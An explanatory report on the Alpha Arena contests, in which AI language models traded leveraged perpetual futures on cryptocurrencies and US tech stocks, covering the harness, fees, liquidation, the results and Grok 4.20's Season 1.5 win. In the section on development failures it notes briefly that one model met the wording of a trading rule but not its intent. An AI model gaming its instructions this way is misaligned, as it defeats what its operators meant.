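# Grok 4.20's win in Alpha Arena Season 1.5, the live AI trading contest

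## What was won, and the terms needed to read the result

Alpha Arena is a series of public contests in which AI language models trade real money without human help. It is run by Nof1, a technology startup founded by Jay Azhang. In Season 1.5, from 20 November to 3 December 2025, eight models traded contracts on US technology stocks. Each model had $10,000 in each of four parallel competitions, which made 32 accounts and a total of $320,000, as ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) reported on the opening day. The winner, entered as "Mystery Model", turned out to be an unreleased version of Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The win made headlines six weeks after the contest ended. On 15 January 2026, Musk joked on X that he now saw a way to pay for his graphics processors, and the next day Gairola (2026) reported a gain of 10 to 12 per cent in *Elon Musk's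 Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading*.

### How a language model places a trade

A language model reads and writes text, so it needs a surrounding program, called a harness, to trade on a market. Nof1 described its harness in October 2025, during the first season, in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Every two or three minutes, the program sent each model instructions and updated data: recent prices and trading volumes, some standard indicators computed from them, and the model's own cash, open positions and return so far. The model replied with a short structured text that gave the asset, direction, quantity, leverage, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the prices at which to exit. The program then passed the order to Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange.

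One trade from that season shows how the loop works. At 10:10 New York time on 19 October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a page showing bitcoin at $107,982.50 and its own account at $10,258.87. It ordered 0.62 bitcoin at 20 times leverage, with an exit at $111,000 if the price rose and at $106,361 if it fell, and gave its confidence as 0.72. The order went through at $108,026. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the program had the model evaluate the position 443 times, and each time the model kept it. The position closed automatically when the price reached $111,000, for a profit of about $1,840 before fees.

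### Perpetual futures, leverage and liquidation

Claude's bitcoin trade and the stock trades in Season 1.5 were all in perpetual futures, contracts that track the price of an asset and have no expiry date. The models never owned the bitcoin or the shares themselves. A long position gains when the price rises, and a short position gains when it falls. Perpetual futures were old in cryptocurrency but very new for stocks. The Defiant's *Tokenized Equity Market on Hyperliquid Heats Up* reported the launch of Nvidia and Tesla perpetuals on Hyperliquid in November 2025, the month the contest opened.

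An ordinary future settles on a fixed date at the price of the asset, and the approach of that date pulls the two prices together. A perpetual future has no such date, so the exchange uses funding payments instead. Every hour one side of the market pays the other: longs pay shorts when the contract trades above the asset's price, and shorts pay longs when it trades below. The exchange keeps nothing. Hyperliquid's *Funding* gives the standard rate for eight hours, one eighth of which falls due each hour, as

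funding rate = P + (I − P, limited to between −0.05% and +0.05%)

where P is the average gap between contract and asset price, as a share of the asset price, and I is a fixed interest rate of 0.01 per cent. When the gap is close to zero the rate comes to 0.01 per cent, which longs pay. On a $10,000 position that is $1 every eight hours, or $42 over two weeks. A contract trading 1 per cent too high is another matter: the rate rises to 0.95 per cent, and the same position costs $95 every eight hours for as long as the gap lasts.

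Leverage is the size of a position divided by the trader's own money behind it, called margin. With $1,000 of margin at 10 times leverage, a trader controls $10,000 of stock. If the stock rises by 3 per cent, the position gains $300, or 30 per cent of the margin. If it falls by 10 per cent, the trader loses the entire $1,000. The table shows results for the same $1,000 at four levels of leverage, with Hyperliquid's basic fee of 0.045 per cent for an order that executes at once.

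| Leverage | Position | Gain if the price rises 3% | Fall that uses up the stake | Fee to open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $30 (3%) | 100% | $0.45 |
| 5 | $5,000 | $150 (15%) | 20% | $2.25 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $300 (30%) | 10% | $4.50 |
| 20 | $20,000 | $600 (60%) | 5% | $9.00 |

In practice, the end comes sooner than the fourth column suggests, because the exchange closes the position by force while some money is left. This is called liquidation. Hyperliquid's *Liquidations* gives the trigger as the maintenance margin, which is half the margin required at the highest leverage the exchange allows on that contract. If the highest leverage is 10 times, the opening margin is 10 per cent of the position and the maintenance margin is 5 per cent. After a fall of size f, the trader in the example has 1,000 − 10,000f dollars left and needs 5 per cent of a position now worth 10,000 × (1 −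 f). These amounts are equal at a fall of 5.3 per cent, about half of what the simple sum gives. If the exchange allows 20 times leverage, the maintenance margin is 2.5 per cent and the trader is liquidated at a fall of 7.7 per cent. Claude's bitcoin trade shows the same gap. At 20 times leverage, the simple sum allows a fall of 5 per cent, but the harness listed a liquidation price 3.75 per cent below the entry.

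All this applies to an isolated position, which is backed only by the money set aside for it. In a cross position, the whole account backs the trade, so liquidation comes later and the trader can lose much more. The stock contracts work the same way because their issuer, trade.xyz, adopts the exchange's rules in its *Liquidation Mechanics*.

Fees apply to the full position, not the stake. At the basic rate in Hyperliquid's *Fees*, opening the $10,000 position costs $4.50 and closing it costs about the same, so a round trip takes 0.9 per cent of the trader's $1,000. Fifty round trips take 45 per cent, even if every trade breaks even on price. For stock contracts, the rate depends on the issuer's settings. Datawallet's *Hyperliquid Fees Explained* gives the usual rate as double the basic one, but a discount scheme for new markets cuts it to 0.009 per cent or less. The same order costs $9 at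 the usual rate and less than $1 with the discount.

Fees in Season 1.5 added up to large sums, whatever the exact rate. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a school research project by Lu and Wang based on the public account data, found that one account of the Chinese model DeepSeek had paid $1,305 in fees and another $1,923. Each account had started with $10,000. The data run to 12 December because the accounts kept trading after the official close.

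### Return, Sharpe ratio, beta and alpha

The plainest measure of a trader is the return:

return = (final value − starting value) / starting value

An account that goes from $10,000 to $11,000 has returned 10 per cent. The figure leaves out how rough the ride was, and at high leverage the same 10 per cent may have passed within an inch of liquidation. The Sharpe ratio brings this in by setting the average return against its variability:

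Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) / standard deviation of returns

The risk-free rate is what the money would have earned in something safe, such as short-term government debt. A trader who averages 1 per cent a week, with a risk-free rate of 0.1 per cent and a standard deviation of 3 per cent, has a weekly Sharpe ratio of 0.3. The ratio grows with the length of the period, so ratios for different periods are not comparable. Nof1 sent each model a page of numbers that included its own ratio. Shortly before the bitcoin position closed, Claude's account was up 23 per cent in under three days, but the ratio on the page was only 0.026, presumably because the harness computed it over intervals of minutes.

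Neither measure separates the trader from the market. For that there is beta, the strength with which a portfolio moves with the market as a whole:

beta = covariance of portfolio and market returns / variance of market returns

A portfolio with a beta of 1.5 tends to rise by 3 per cent when the market rises by 2 per cent, and to fall by 3 per cent when the market falls by 2. A portfolio of short positions usually has a negative beta. Alpha is the return left over once market exposure has been accounted for:

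alpha = portfolio return − [risk-free rate + beta × (market return − risk-free rate)]

If a portfolio with a beta of 1.5 returns 10 per cent while the market returns 4 per cent, and the risk-free rate is near zero, 6 points of the return come from market exposure and the other 4 are alpha.

Leverage multiplies beta, so a large return in a leveraged contest is hard to interpret. Someone who puts all their money into a stock index contract at 10 times leverage has a beta of about 10 and an alpha of about zero, even if a good week brings a large return. According to Lu and Wang's table, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, opened 3.3 per cent higher on 3 December than on 19 November. An account with a steady beta of 3.6 would have made about 12 per cent from that rise alone, before costs. An account's actual beta is hard to estimate reliably. Lu and Wang calculated a beta with an absolute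 value of 3.16 for one DeepSeek account, but they had only four weekly returns, so one unusual week could change the estimate a lot.

Market moves outweigh language models' decisions outside contests too. In *MemTrial*, Wu, Cai and Wang (2026) had models draft several portfolios for each date and scored them by return minus a penalty for risk. In all four test settings, the drafts' average score rose and fell with the score of an equally weighted portfolio of all the assets, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement). Accounts that can go short, as in Alpha Arena, need not follow the market so closely.

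### Why the contest ran live

Traders usually test a strategy with a backtest, which applies the strategy's rules to past prices and calculates what they would have earned. A backtest takes minutes and can cover decades, so for most strategies two weeks of live trading would be a poor substitute.

Language models are different because their training text covers the past. A Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor gives the example of testing a present-day model on the market of March 2020. The model can trade on information from its training about how that month turned out, a problem called lookahead bias. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) traces the bias to training text that often includes both the original news and later articles on the market's reaction. A model learns from these that a company announced a loan and that its shares then jumped.

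*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares the returns of five published trading agents before and after the training data of their underlying model ended. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, over two half-years. The market rose 13.8 per cent in the first, in the middle of 2021, and 13.4 per cent in the second, in late 2024. The agents' returns were between 50 and 72 per cent lower in the second period, which the model could not have read about. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3, an earlier xAI model, 2,000 questions about market events of 2022 and early 2023. Average accuracy was 85 per cent on share prices for given days and 93 per cent on how shares had reacted to particular events.

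The recall is strong evidence, but the fall in returns is weaker, because 2021 and 2024 differed in more than whether GPT-4o's training text covered them. *DatedGPT* (2026) makes a tighter comparison between models whose training text stops before the test year and later versions from the same families whose training text runs past it. It found a real but smaller bias. In one family, the bias raised the average return from 28.3 to 33.0 hundredths of a per cent and the Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65. In a weaker family, the Sharpe ratio rose from 0.86 to 1.46.

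Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date only partly suppresses its knowledge of later facts, according to earlier work reviewed in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026). A live contest removes this problem because no training text can contain next week's prices. Nof1 also used real money because simulated trading leaves out much of the difficulty of getting orders filled against real counterparties who are trying to profit from the other side of the trade.

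The drawback of a live contest is the time it takes. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, describe a trap in which long backtests mislead and the period after a model's training is too short for reliable statistics. A live contest still has the second problem. Nof1 acknowledged this during the first season, warning that early successes might be luck and that one run could not establish a permanent best trading model.

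## The first season in cryptocurrencies, October to November 2025

The first season of Alpha Arena opened on 18 October 2025 with six models. Nof1 wanted to know whether a language model, "with minimal guidance", could act as a "zero-shot systematic trading model". Zero-shot means the model gets no worked examples or special training for the task. A systematic trader uses a consistent method to make each decision from data.

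### The case against exams

Most AI benchmarks are exams with fixed questions and known answers. Nof1 argued that they mostly reward pattern-matching and don't test long-range decisions, adaptation or the ability to keep working when conditions change. They also become less reliable over time, because the questions get into training data and models then score well partly from memory. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) adds that the leading companies contribute to this by keeping their models closed, since anyone testing one must send the questions to its owner, who can then train on them.

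A live market avoids this problem, but skill is much harder to measure than profit. An exam of a thousand questions gives a model a thousand separate chances to be right or wrong. Two weeks of trading six cryptocurrencies that tend to rise and fall together gives it far fewer, however many trades it makes.

Nof1 also wanted an audience because it hoped to draw AI research away from exams. Cryptocurrencies suited this aim because they trade around the clock and Hyperliquid's public records let outsiders check that each trade took place. The company allowed leverage partly to speed up the results and partly to stress-test the models' risk control.

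### From data to order

The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, xAI's Grok 4 and two from China, DeepSeek v3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Each had $10,000 and could trade bitcoin, ether, Solana, BNB, Dogecoin and XRP. All received the same instructions and data. Nof1 set every model except Qwen3-Max to its highest reasoning setting and trained none of them for trading.

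At each call the harness sent every model two texts. The first, which Nof1 kept private, covered expected fees, the sizing of positions and the format of the answer. The second held the data. In the published example, the bitcoin block gives the last ten prices at three-minute intervals, oldest first, and three common indicators computed from them:

- the exponential moving average (EMA), an average of past prices in which the newest count most;
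- the MACD, the gap between a fast and a slow moving average, which is positive when the price has been gaining;
- the relative strength index (RSI), which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when recent moves have mostly been upward.

A shorter block repeated the indicators on a four-hour scale and added trading volume. The models also received the funding rate and the total size of open contracts for each coin. They had no news and no tools for finding any, so they could only infer it from the numerical data.

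The model then reasoned in writing and chose one of four actions: buy to enter, sell to enter, hold or close. Each entry needed a size, leverage, a confidence score, a short justification and an exit plan. The plan included a profit target and a stop loss, the prices at which to take a gain or cut a loss. It also included an invalidation condition, a signal specified in advance that would void the trade's rationale. The position could close automatically at a target price, but the invalidation condition took effect only if the model detected at a later call that it had been met.

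The harness gave the models no record of their past decisions except a list of open positions with the exit plan for each. A model could not add to or reduce a position, so it could only hold or close an open trade. Claude therefore assessed the market afresh in each of its 443 evaluations of its bitcoin position, with the old plan included, at an average of one every two minutes and eight seconds. At that pace, each model made over 11,000 decisions in the season.

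### Claude's bitcoin trade

When Claude bought bitcoin on the morning of 19 October, it had $8,309 in cash and held XRP worth $12,387, on which it was $493 ahead. In its reasoning, it set aside 40 per cent of the cash, about $3,323, as margin. At 20 times leverage, that bought about $66,500 worth of bitcoin, or 0.62 bitcoin. This position alone was six and a half times the value of the account.

Claude justified the purchase by citing a price breakout from a narrow range, a positive MACD and an RSI of 62.5, which it thought left room for a further rise. The four-hour data were less encouraging, with the price below the longer of the two moving averages and the MACD at −1,126. Claude's reasoning about bitcoin mentioned only one four-hour figure, an RSI that had recovered to 45. Its invalidation condition was that RSI falling below 40.

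The exit prices fixed what the trade could win or lose. At the stop loss of $106,361, Claude would have lost 0.62 × (108,026 − 106,361) = $1,032, a tenth of the account. At the target of $111,000 it would gain 0.62 × (111,000 − 108,026) = $1,844. Suppose that the price wanders with no tendency to rise or fall, and that the trader simply waits for one of the two exits. The chance of reaching the target first is then

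(entry − stop) / (target − stop) = 1,665 / 4,639 = 36 per cent.

A trader who chose the direction by coin toss and set the same distances would therefore make this profit more than one time in three, and would break even over many attempts, before costs. Claude's stated confidence was 0.72, twice that chance, but one successful trade is not enough to tell which figure was more accurate.

At 01:54 the next morning, bitcoin stood at $110,857.50, $142.50 short of the target. Claude noted how close it was and left the automatic exit in place, which triggered moments later. Bitcoin had contributed $1,756 of the $2,037 that the account had gained since the purchase. Empire's *AI trades on Hyperliquid*, a newsletter written a few hours afterwards, called it the best trade of the contest so far. Empire gives a purchase of $66,978, a sale of $68,844 and a profit of $1,807. That profit is $59 less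 than the difference between the purchase and the sale, which is about what Hyperliquid's basic fee on the two orders would be.

### How the standings changed

Claude was in third place that morning, two and a half days into the contest. DeepSeek led with a gain of 35.5 per cent, and Grok 4 was second with 31 per cent. Bitcoin had gained 3.5 per cent over the same period. Empire found that all the models held long positions at between 8 and 20 times leverage, so the rising market explains much of the early success. GPT-5 and Gemini had nevertheless lost about 30 per cent each. Gemini lost $750 on one trade when it shorted 0.3 bitcoin at $106,646 and closed the position after the price had risen to $109,049.

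Around 22 October the market turned and pushed most accounts into loss, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max recovered, and by about 27 October both had more than doubled their money, as Ross recorded at the time. Both then fell back. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* lists the account values for 31 October, three days before the close.

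There are two versions of the final values. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025) attributes its list to Azhang, Nof1's founder. The table shows Sina's percentages converted into dollars.

| Model | 20 October (Empire) | 31 October (Datawallet) | Close (ForkLog) | Close (Sina) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $10,716 | $13,121 | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $13,553 | $14,764 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
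| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $12,347 | $8,835 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Grok 4 | $13,085 | $6,119 | $4,208 | $5,470 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $6,708 | $3,307 | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| GPT-5 | $7,189 | $2,473 | $4,126 | $3,734 |

Both versions have Qwen3-Max winning with a gain of 22.3 per cent, DeepSeek second with 4.9 per cent and the four American models with heavy losses, but they differ on the size of those losses. ForkLog's list is attributed to the founder, but ForkLog noted that the contest's website showed worse figures. Sina's figures have more support elsewhere. *Alibaba's Qwen3-Max Wins nof1 AI Crypto Trading Challenge With 22% Gain* (2025) printed the same losses, rounded, on 4 November. *Alibaba's Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models* (Malik, 2025) gives GPT-5's loss as 62.66 per cent, citing the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen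 wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*, which cites the organisers, also puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62 per cent, whereas ForkLog's balance implies a loss of 59 per cent.

The amounts are similar in both lists, at about $5,450 for fourth place and between $4,200 and $4,350 for fifth. The lists differ on which amount belonged to Grok 4 and which to Gemini, so the names may be swapped in one of them. Grok 4 was far ahead of Gemini on 31 October, which fits Sina's order better.

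Grok 4, the predecessor of the model that won Season 1.5 a month later, therefore lost 45 per cent of its starting money according to the better-supported figures, or 58 per cent according to ForkLog's. Its losses from 20 October, when its account held $13,085, were 58 and 68 per cent respectively.

The ranking at the top depended on the closing date. If the season had ended on 31 October, DeepSeek would have won with a gain of 48 per cent. Over the next three days its account shrank by 29 per cent, while that of GPT-5, in last place, grew by at least half. In his closing post, which ForkLog reproduced, Azhang wrote that Qwen had "pulled ahead at the very end". A ranking that could change within three days is poor evidence that Chinese AI was catching up with American AI or passing it, though Malik saw the result as support for that view.

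### How the models behaved

Nof1 emphasized trading styles more than the ranking. Its published findings draw largely on trial runs before the launch, in which the models behaved quite differently from one another despite having the same instructions.

Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini went short much more often than the others, and Claude almost never did. Grok 4 held its positions longest and traded least, while Gemini traded most. Qwen took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's or Gemini's. It also set its exits closest to the entry price, while Grok 4 and DeepSeek usually set theirs furthest away. Claude and Qwen tended to hold one or two positions at a time, while some others held most or all of the six coins. Gemini was the most likely to override its exit plan and close a position early.

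These styles may not fully explain the results. DeepSeek's exits were as wide as Grok 4's in the trial runs, yet DeepSeek was one of the two models to finish with a profit. Wide exits do let a loss grow larger before the position closes, and Datawallet blames Grok 4's losses on holding too long and getting out late when the market reversed. *Alibaba's Qwen3-Max Wins nof1 AI Crypto Trading Challenge With 22% Gain* credits Qwen's victory to conviction and disciplined exits.

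The models' stated confidence was no better a guide to their results. Qwen routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, but Nof1 found no apparent link with actual performance. In Datawallet's figures, Claude, Grok 4 and Gemini all averaged 66 out of 100 at a time when they had lost 12, 39 and 67 per cent of their money, respectively. Confidence still affected trading because the instructions tied position size to it, so a model that habitually reported high confidence also bet more.

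#### Fees

In early development, trading costs dominated the results because the models traded too often and took quick, tiny gains that the fees wiped out. Nof1 rewrote the instructions to require an exit plan for every trade, encourage fewer and larger positions, and introduce leverage. These changes addressed the losses from fees but put more money at risk in each decision. The season therefore did not show how the models would trade without this guidance, since Nof1 had already written the instructions to correct their most expensive habits.

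Fees were still considerable in the live contest. According to Datawallet, Qwen had paid $1,565 by 31 October and Gemini $1,284, compared with $329 for Grok 4. Qwen's fees were high because its trades were large, while Gemini's were high because it traded often. Sina counts 43 completed trades for Qwen over the whole season and 238 for Gemini. Dividing the fees by those counts gives about $36 per trade for Qwen and $5 for Gemini, which at Hyperliquid's basic rate corresponds to typical positions of very roughly $40,000 and $6,000.

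Sina attributes Gemini's decline to fees, the cost of frequent repositioning, and wrong calls on price direction. The wrong calls probably mattered more. Fees made up about a fifth of the $6,693 Gemini had lost by 31 October, and less than a tenth of Grok 4's loss. Qwen, which won the season, paid more in fees than either.

#### Misread data and muddled plans

Some of the failures in development came from the format and wording of the instructions. The first versions listed prices from newest to oldest and said so, but several models still read them from oldest to newest, which made rising prices look like falling ones. Nof1 fixed this by reversing the list. Another version used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, and the models sometimes guessed correctly and sometimes could not decide. Consistent wording fixed that too.

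The models also had trouble with their own plans. GPT-5 wrote "EMA20 reclaim" in an exit plan, presumably meaning that the price would climb back above its moving average, but in a later call expressed uncertainty about how to apply it. A smaller Qwen model entered a trade at 4,463.70 and planned to take its profit at a gain of 0.5 per cent, but calculated the target as 4,477.47 instead of about 4,486. It later identified the error, hesitated, and kept the position open when it could have taken the profit. In a trial that limited how often a model could choose to do nothing, one model followed the wording of the rule but not its intent.

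Nof1 reported that seemingly trivial changes to the prompt's wording could alter the models' behaviour a good deal, which complicates the comparison of their styles. All six models had the same instructions, so the differences between them must come from the models or from chance, but different instructions might have produced different contrasts. Sina similarly objects that the experiment cannot separate a model's own leanings from the effect of the risk rules in the prompt. Ross suspects that the styles reflect little more than each model's bias towards certain words. In Nof1's favour, the styles stayed consistent across its early trials, even though the rankings changed from run to run.

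### Luck and a short season

Besides warning about luck, Nof1 said during the season that it did not expect any of the models to do well. It listed the prompt's influence, the small sample and the short period as weaknesses of the contest.

While the contest was still running, Ross tested whether luck could explain the results. He wrote a program that traded the same six coins at random, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades, and ran it many times. The program did as well as the leading model in about 10 per cent of runs. This comparison favoured the models, because DeepSeek and Qwen had doubled their money at that point. The leader's result is even weaker evidence of skill because it was the best of six. If six independent random traders each have a 10 per cent chance of doing that well, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent. Most of the gains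 had gone by the time Ross published on 14 November, and he concluded that none of the models had done better than random.

The losses do not prove that language models cannot trade. According to ForkLog, Azhang said that Nof1 had deliberately put the models in a difficult position. They handle long series of numbers poorly but were given only numbers. They also had no record of their past decisions, which left them little chance to learn from mistakes. Ross thought that news and social media posts would suit them better than lagging indicators, though he doubted that any such model could solve the problem. For the next season, Azhang planned to test several prompts in parallel.

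## How Season 1.5 was set up, November 2025

For the new season, Nof1 kept the $10,000 accounts and the exchange but changed almost everything else. The models traded US technology stocks instead of cryptocurrencies, received news as well as numbers, and competed under four sets of rules at once. Azhang opened the season with a post that ForkLog reproduced: "Most AI benchmarks test knowledge, our goal is to test judgement".

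### Entrants and dates

Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 returned from the first season. Nof1 replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro. It also added Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the Mystery Model, which ForkLog described on opening day as a secret model from a leading laboratory. The Mystery Model was Grok 4.20, so xAI had two of the eight entries.

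The fullest timetable is in Lu's *Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, the full paper behind the school project by Lu and Wang. It gives a test phase from 12 to 20 November, the official season from 20 November to 3 December, and a further period to 12 December in which the accounts kept trading. Azhang's post is dated 19 November, a difference that time zones could explain. The US stock market was open on only nine of the official season's fourteen days because of two weekends and Thanksgiving.

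It is unclear whether the test week counted towards the result. Lu's tables show the accounts starting at $10,000 on 12 November and continuing without a reset. On 19 November, DeepSeek's New Baseline account stood at $10,291 and Grok 4.20's at $10,409. The tables contain copying errors, so they are weak evidence that the balances carried over. If Nof1 did keep those balances, a return measured from $10,000 covers three weeks and should be compared with the market over the same period. The S&P 500 fell 0.1 per cent from 12 November to 3 December, although it rose 3.3 per cent from 19 November.

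### The four modes

New Baseline was the reference mode, with no special restrictions. According to Lu, who cites Nof1's own page, it had a heavily revised prompt and harness and drew on much wider data. The models now received news, measures of market mood, company fundamentals such as sales and profits, and data from index order books, which list the offers to buy and sell that are waiting to be filled. ForkLog also lists memory and "reflexive self-improvement", which presumably means that a model could review its earlier decisions and adjust.

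These additions addressed two of the main complaints about the first season, in which the models had only numbers and no record of their past actions. The models probably could not search for news themselves, since ThinkAdvisor lists web searches among the features planned for Season 2, along with longer thinking and several steps per decision. The harness must therefore have supplied the news in Season 1.5, so Nof1's choice of what to include influenced the results.

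Monk Mode changed the instructions to favour caution. The prompt emphasised "capital preservation, survival, and stronger risk management practices", set risk and trading thresholds, and encouraged the models to act less often. Sina describes the main restriction as a strict, compulsory stop loss. None of these descriptions mentions a cap on leverage, and Lu's figures for seven of the eight models suggest that any cap was loose.

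| Model | Average leverage, New Baseline | Average leverage, Monk Mode | Fees, New Baseline | Fees, Monk Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 9.1 | 5.7 | $966 | $298 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.1 | 8.6 | $907 | $529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.9 | 8.8 | $2,086 | $364 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.4 | 8.8 | $1,876 | $1,067 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 9.2 | 8.5 | $2,114 | $1,830 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8.6 | 7.1 | $1,299 | $582 |
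| DeepSeek v3.1 | 9.4 | 9.4 | $1,305 | $1,923 |

Only Grok 4.20 and, to a lesser extent, Qwen3-Max borrowed much less in Monk Mode. Together, the seven models paid 38 per cent less in fees, though DeepSeek's own fees did not fall. Fees depend on the value traded, so most of the models traded less often, in smaller amounts, or both.

Trade counts are less reliable because the exchange can fill one order in several pieces, and the records list each piece separately. Lu counts about 1,005 trades for Grok 4.20 in Monk Mode from 3 to 12 December and about 200 in New Baseline, even though the fees were much lower in Monk Mode. One extract shows nine purchases of the index contract within three seconds, all at $25,732. These were more likely pieces of a single order, though Lu reads them as a strategy of testing the market with small trades.

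In Situational Awareness, each model could see its rank and its rivals' account values, and its aim was to finish first. The hosts of Limitless, an AI podcast, suggest that the models could also see each other's trades. ForkLog, Lu and Sina mention only results and rankings, so the models probably couldn't copy each other's trades directly.

Aiming for first place can change which trades make sense. Suppose a model has $9,000 near the end and the leader has $12,000 in cash. If the model stops trading, it will lose. A bet with an even chance of gaining or losing $4,000 makes nothing on average before costs, but it gives the model a 50 per cent chance of winning. The leader should take less risk. A good result in this mode may therefore come from a gamble that an investor would not want.

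Max Leverage required high leverage on every trade, according to ForkLog. Lu gives the levels as 20 times for the Nasdaq index contract and 10 times for everything else. Lu's paper cites Nof1's page for the wording of New Baseline and Monk Mode but gives no source for the leverage rule. Lu's numbers are plausible, because Blockworks Research's *Weekends are for trading*, written a month before the season, uses a maximum of 20 times in its example of an index contract and expects lower limits for individual stocks. Nof1 may have told the models to use the highest leverage the exchange allowed. Sina, however, reports that Nof1 lifted the limits on leverage, which would have left the choice to the models. One Limitless host guessed 20 to 50 times before settling on about 30.

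Under the liquidation rule, an isolated long position at those maximums is liquidated if the index falls by about 2.6 per cent or a stock by about 5.3 per cent. Hyperliquid Guide, a referral site, reports that stock contracts on trade.xyz originally allowed only isolated positions. Models could still vary how much they bet at a given leverage. At 20 times leverage, a model could put up $500 of its $10,000 to hold $10,000 of the index, the same exposure as putting the whole account into an index fund, or put up $5,000 to hold $100,000.

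### Contracts on stocks

The models traded with real money in a real market, as later headlines about live stock trading said, but they owned no shares. Hyperliquid lets outside companies launch their own markets on its exchange, and trade.xyz was the first to do so. trade.xyz's *Overview* describes its products as cash-settled perpetual futures on assets other than cryptocurrencies. Gains and losses are in USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar.

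The first of these contracts, XYZ100, follows an index of 100 large non-financial companies and serves as a Nasdaq-100 contract. Sina and Lu both list it, along with contracts on Tesla, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Palantir. For the sixth stock, Sina lists Amazon and Lu lists Apple. Lu reproduces trades in the index and the five agreed stocks, but none in Apple or Amazon. Apple is slightly more likely, because Lu cites trading records for the list, while Sina's article appeared a year later and gives no source.

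The models had little room to diversify because there were so few contracts, and long positions in several of them were much the same bet. All the companies are in technology or closely tied to it, and the index contains the same large companies. Lu gives betas of 1.08 for Microsoft, 1.10 for the index and 1.9 for Tesla.

Someone who buys Microsoft shares through a broker owns part of the company, with dividends and votes, and can keep the shares through any fall in price if they did not borrow. The holder of a Microsoft perpetual has only a claim on the change in price, makes or receives funding payments every hour, and loses the position if the margin runs too low. A US broker generally lends a customer up to half the price of a share, allowing leverage of 2. On 12 December, shortly after the season, Grok 4.20 closed a Microsoft position worth $41,360, about four times the roughly $10,300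 its account had held two days earlier.

Trading hours are also much longer. Bloomberg's *Stocks Go 24-7 in New Crypto Betting Markets With 100x Leverage* (2025), published three days before the season began, described the new markets as having "no brokers and no closing bell". One of Grok 4.20's Monk Mode trades, a $5,160 sale of Palantir contracts, is time-stamped 05:00 on Friday 21 November, before the New York opening whether the clock was on Eastern or Pacific time.

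The models traded in a public market, though Lu's paper mistakenly describes all trades as taking place among the eight AI participants. The market was still small and new. In late October, the Tesla and Nvidia contracts were not yet actively traded, according to Blockworks' *Perps for the people* (2025). Blockworks Research counted $5.2 million of trading in XYZ100 on Saturday 18 October and $7.9 million the next day. For comparison, The Defiant's *Tokenized Nasdaq Futures Enter Top 10 by Volume on Hyperliquid* reports more than $225 billion of trading in the main Nasdaq-100 future on 2 October, a weekday. Orders in a small market usually move the price more, which makes frequent trading more expensive.

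### Prices when the stock market is closed

A perpetual needs an outside price to follow. While the underlying market is open, trade.xyz publishes a reference price, or oracle price, based on trading elsewhere. In October 2025, the XYZ100 oracle took the price of a conventional Nasdaq-100 future and adjusted it to estimate the index's own value that day. For US stocks, trade.xyz's late-2026 documentation describes outside prices as almost continuous from Sunday evening to Friday evening, New York time, because some venues trade shares before the opening, after the close and overnight.

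At the weekend, trade.xyz starts from the last outside price and moves the oracle according to the orders on Hyperliquid itself. It calculates the average price at which a trader could immediately sell or buy a set amount. If buyers are offering more than the oracle price, the gap is positive. If sellers are asking less, it is negative, and otherwise it is zero. The oracle then moves part of the way:

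new price = old price + (1 − e^(−t/τ)) × gap

Here t is the time since the last update, and τ, which was eight hours in October 2025, sets how fast the oracle moves. Suppose the price was $10,000 on Friday and orders now consistently point to $10,100. The oracle moves by about one cent in the first three seconds and reaches roughly $10,012 after an hour and $10,063 after eight hours. Blockworks Research gives a move of $9.50 every three seconds, but it appears to have mistaken the largest step allowed for the normal one. Under the documented formula, the oracle would move that far in one step only if at least 48 minutes had passed since the last update. By late 2026, trade.xyz had shortened τ to 30 minutes.

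Account values and liquidations depend on a second figure, the mark price. It is the median of three numbers: the oracle price, the oracle price plus a short-term average of the gap between the contract's price and the oracle price, and the median of the best bid, the best offer and the last trade. This limits the effect of an odd trade or a brief burst of orders. In October 2025, the mark price also had to stay within a fixed percentage of Friday's close, calculated as one divided by the contract's maximum leverage. For a contract with maximum leverage of 20 times, the limit was 5 per cent in either direction.

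A long index position opened at 20 times leverage near Friday's close could still be liquidated over the weekend, because a fall of only 2.6 per cent was enough. At 5 times leverage, liquidation took a fall of about 18 per cent, and the position was safe until outside prices returned. The oracle then switched back to the outside price at its next update, about three seconds later, so a weekend's news could affect the accounts almost at once. The models took this risk. GPT-5.1 wrote that it was keeping its long positions over a weekend despite possible economic news, in a public note that the Limitless hosts read out.

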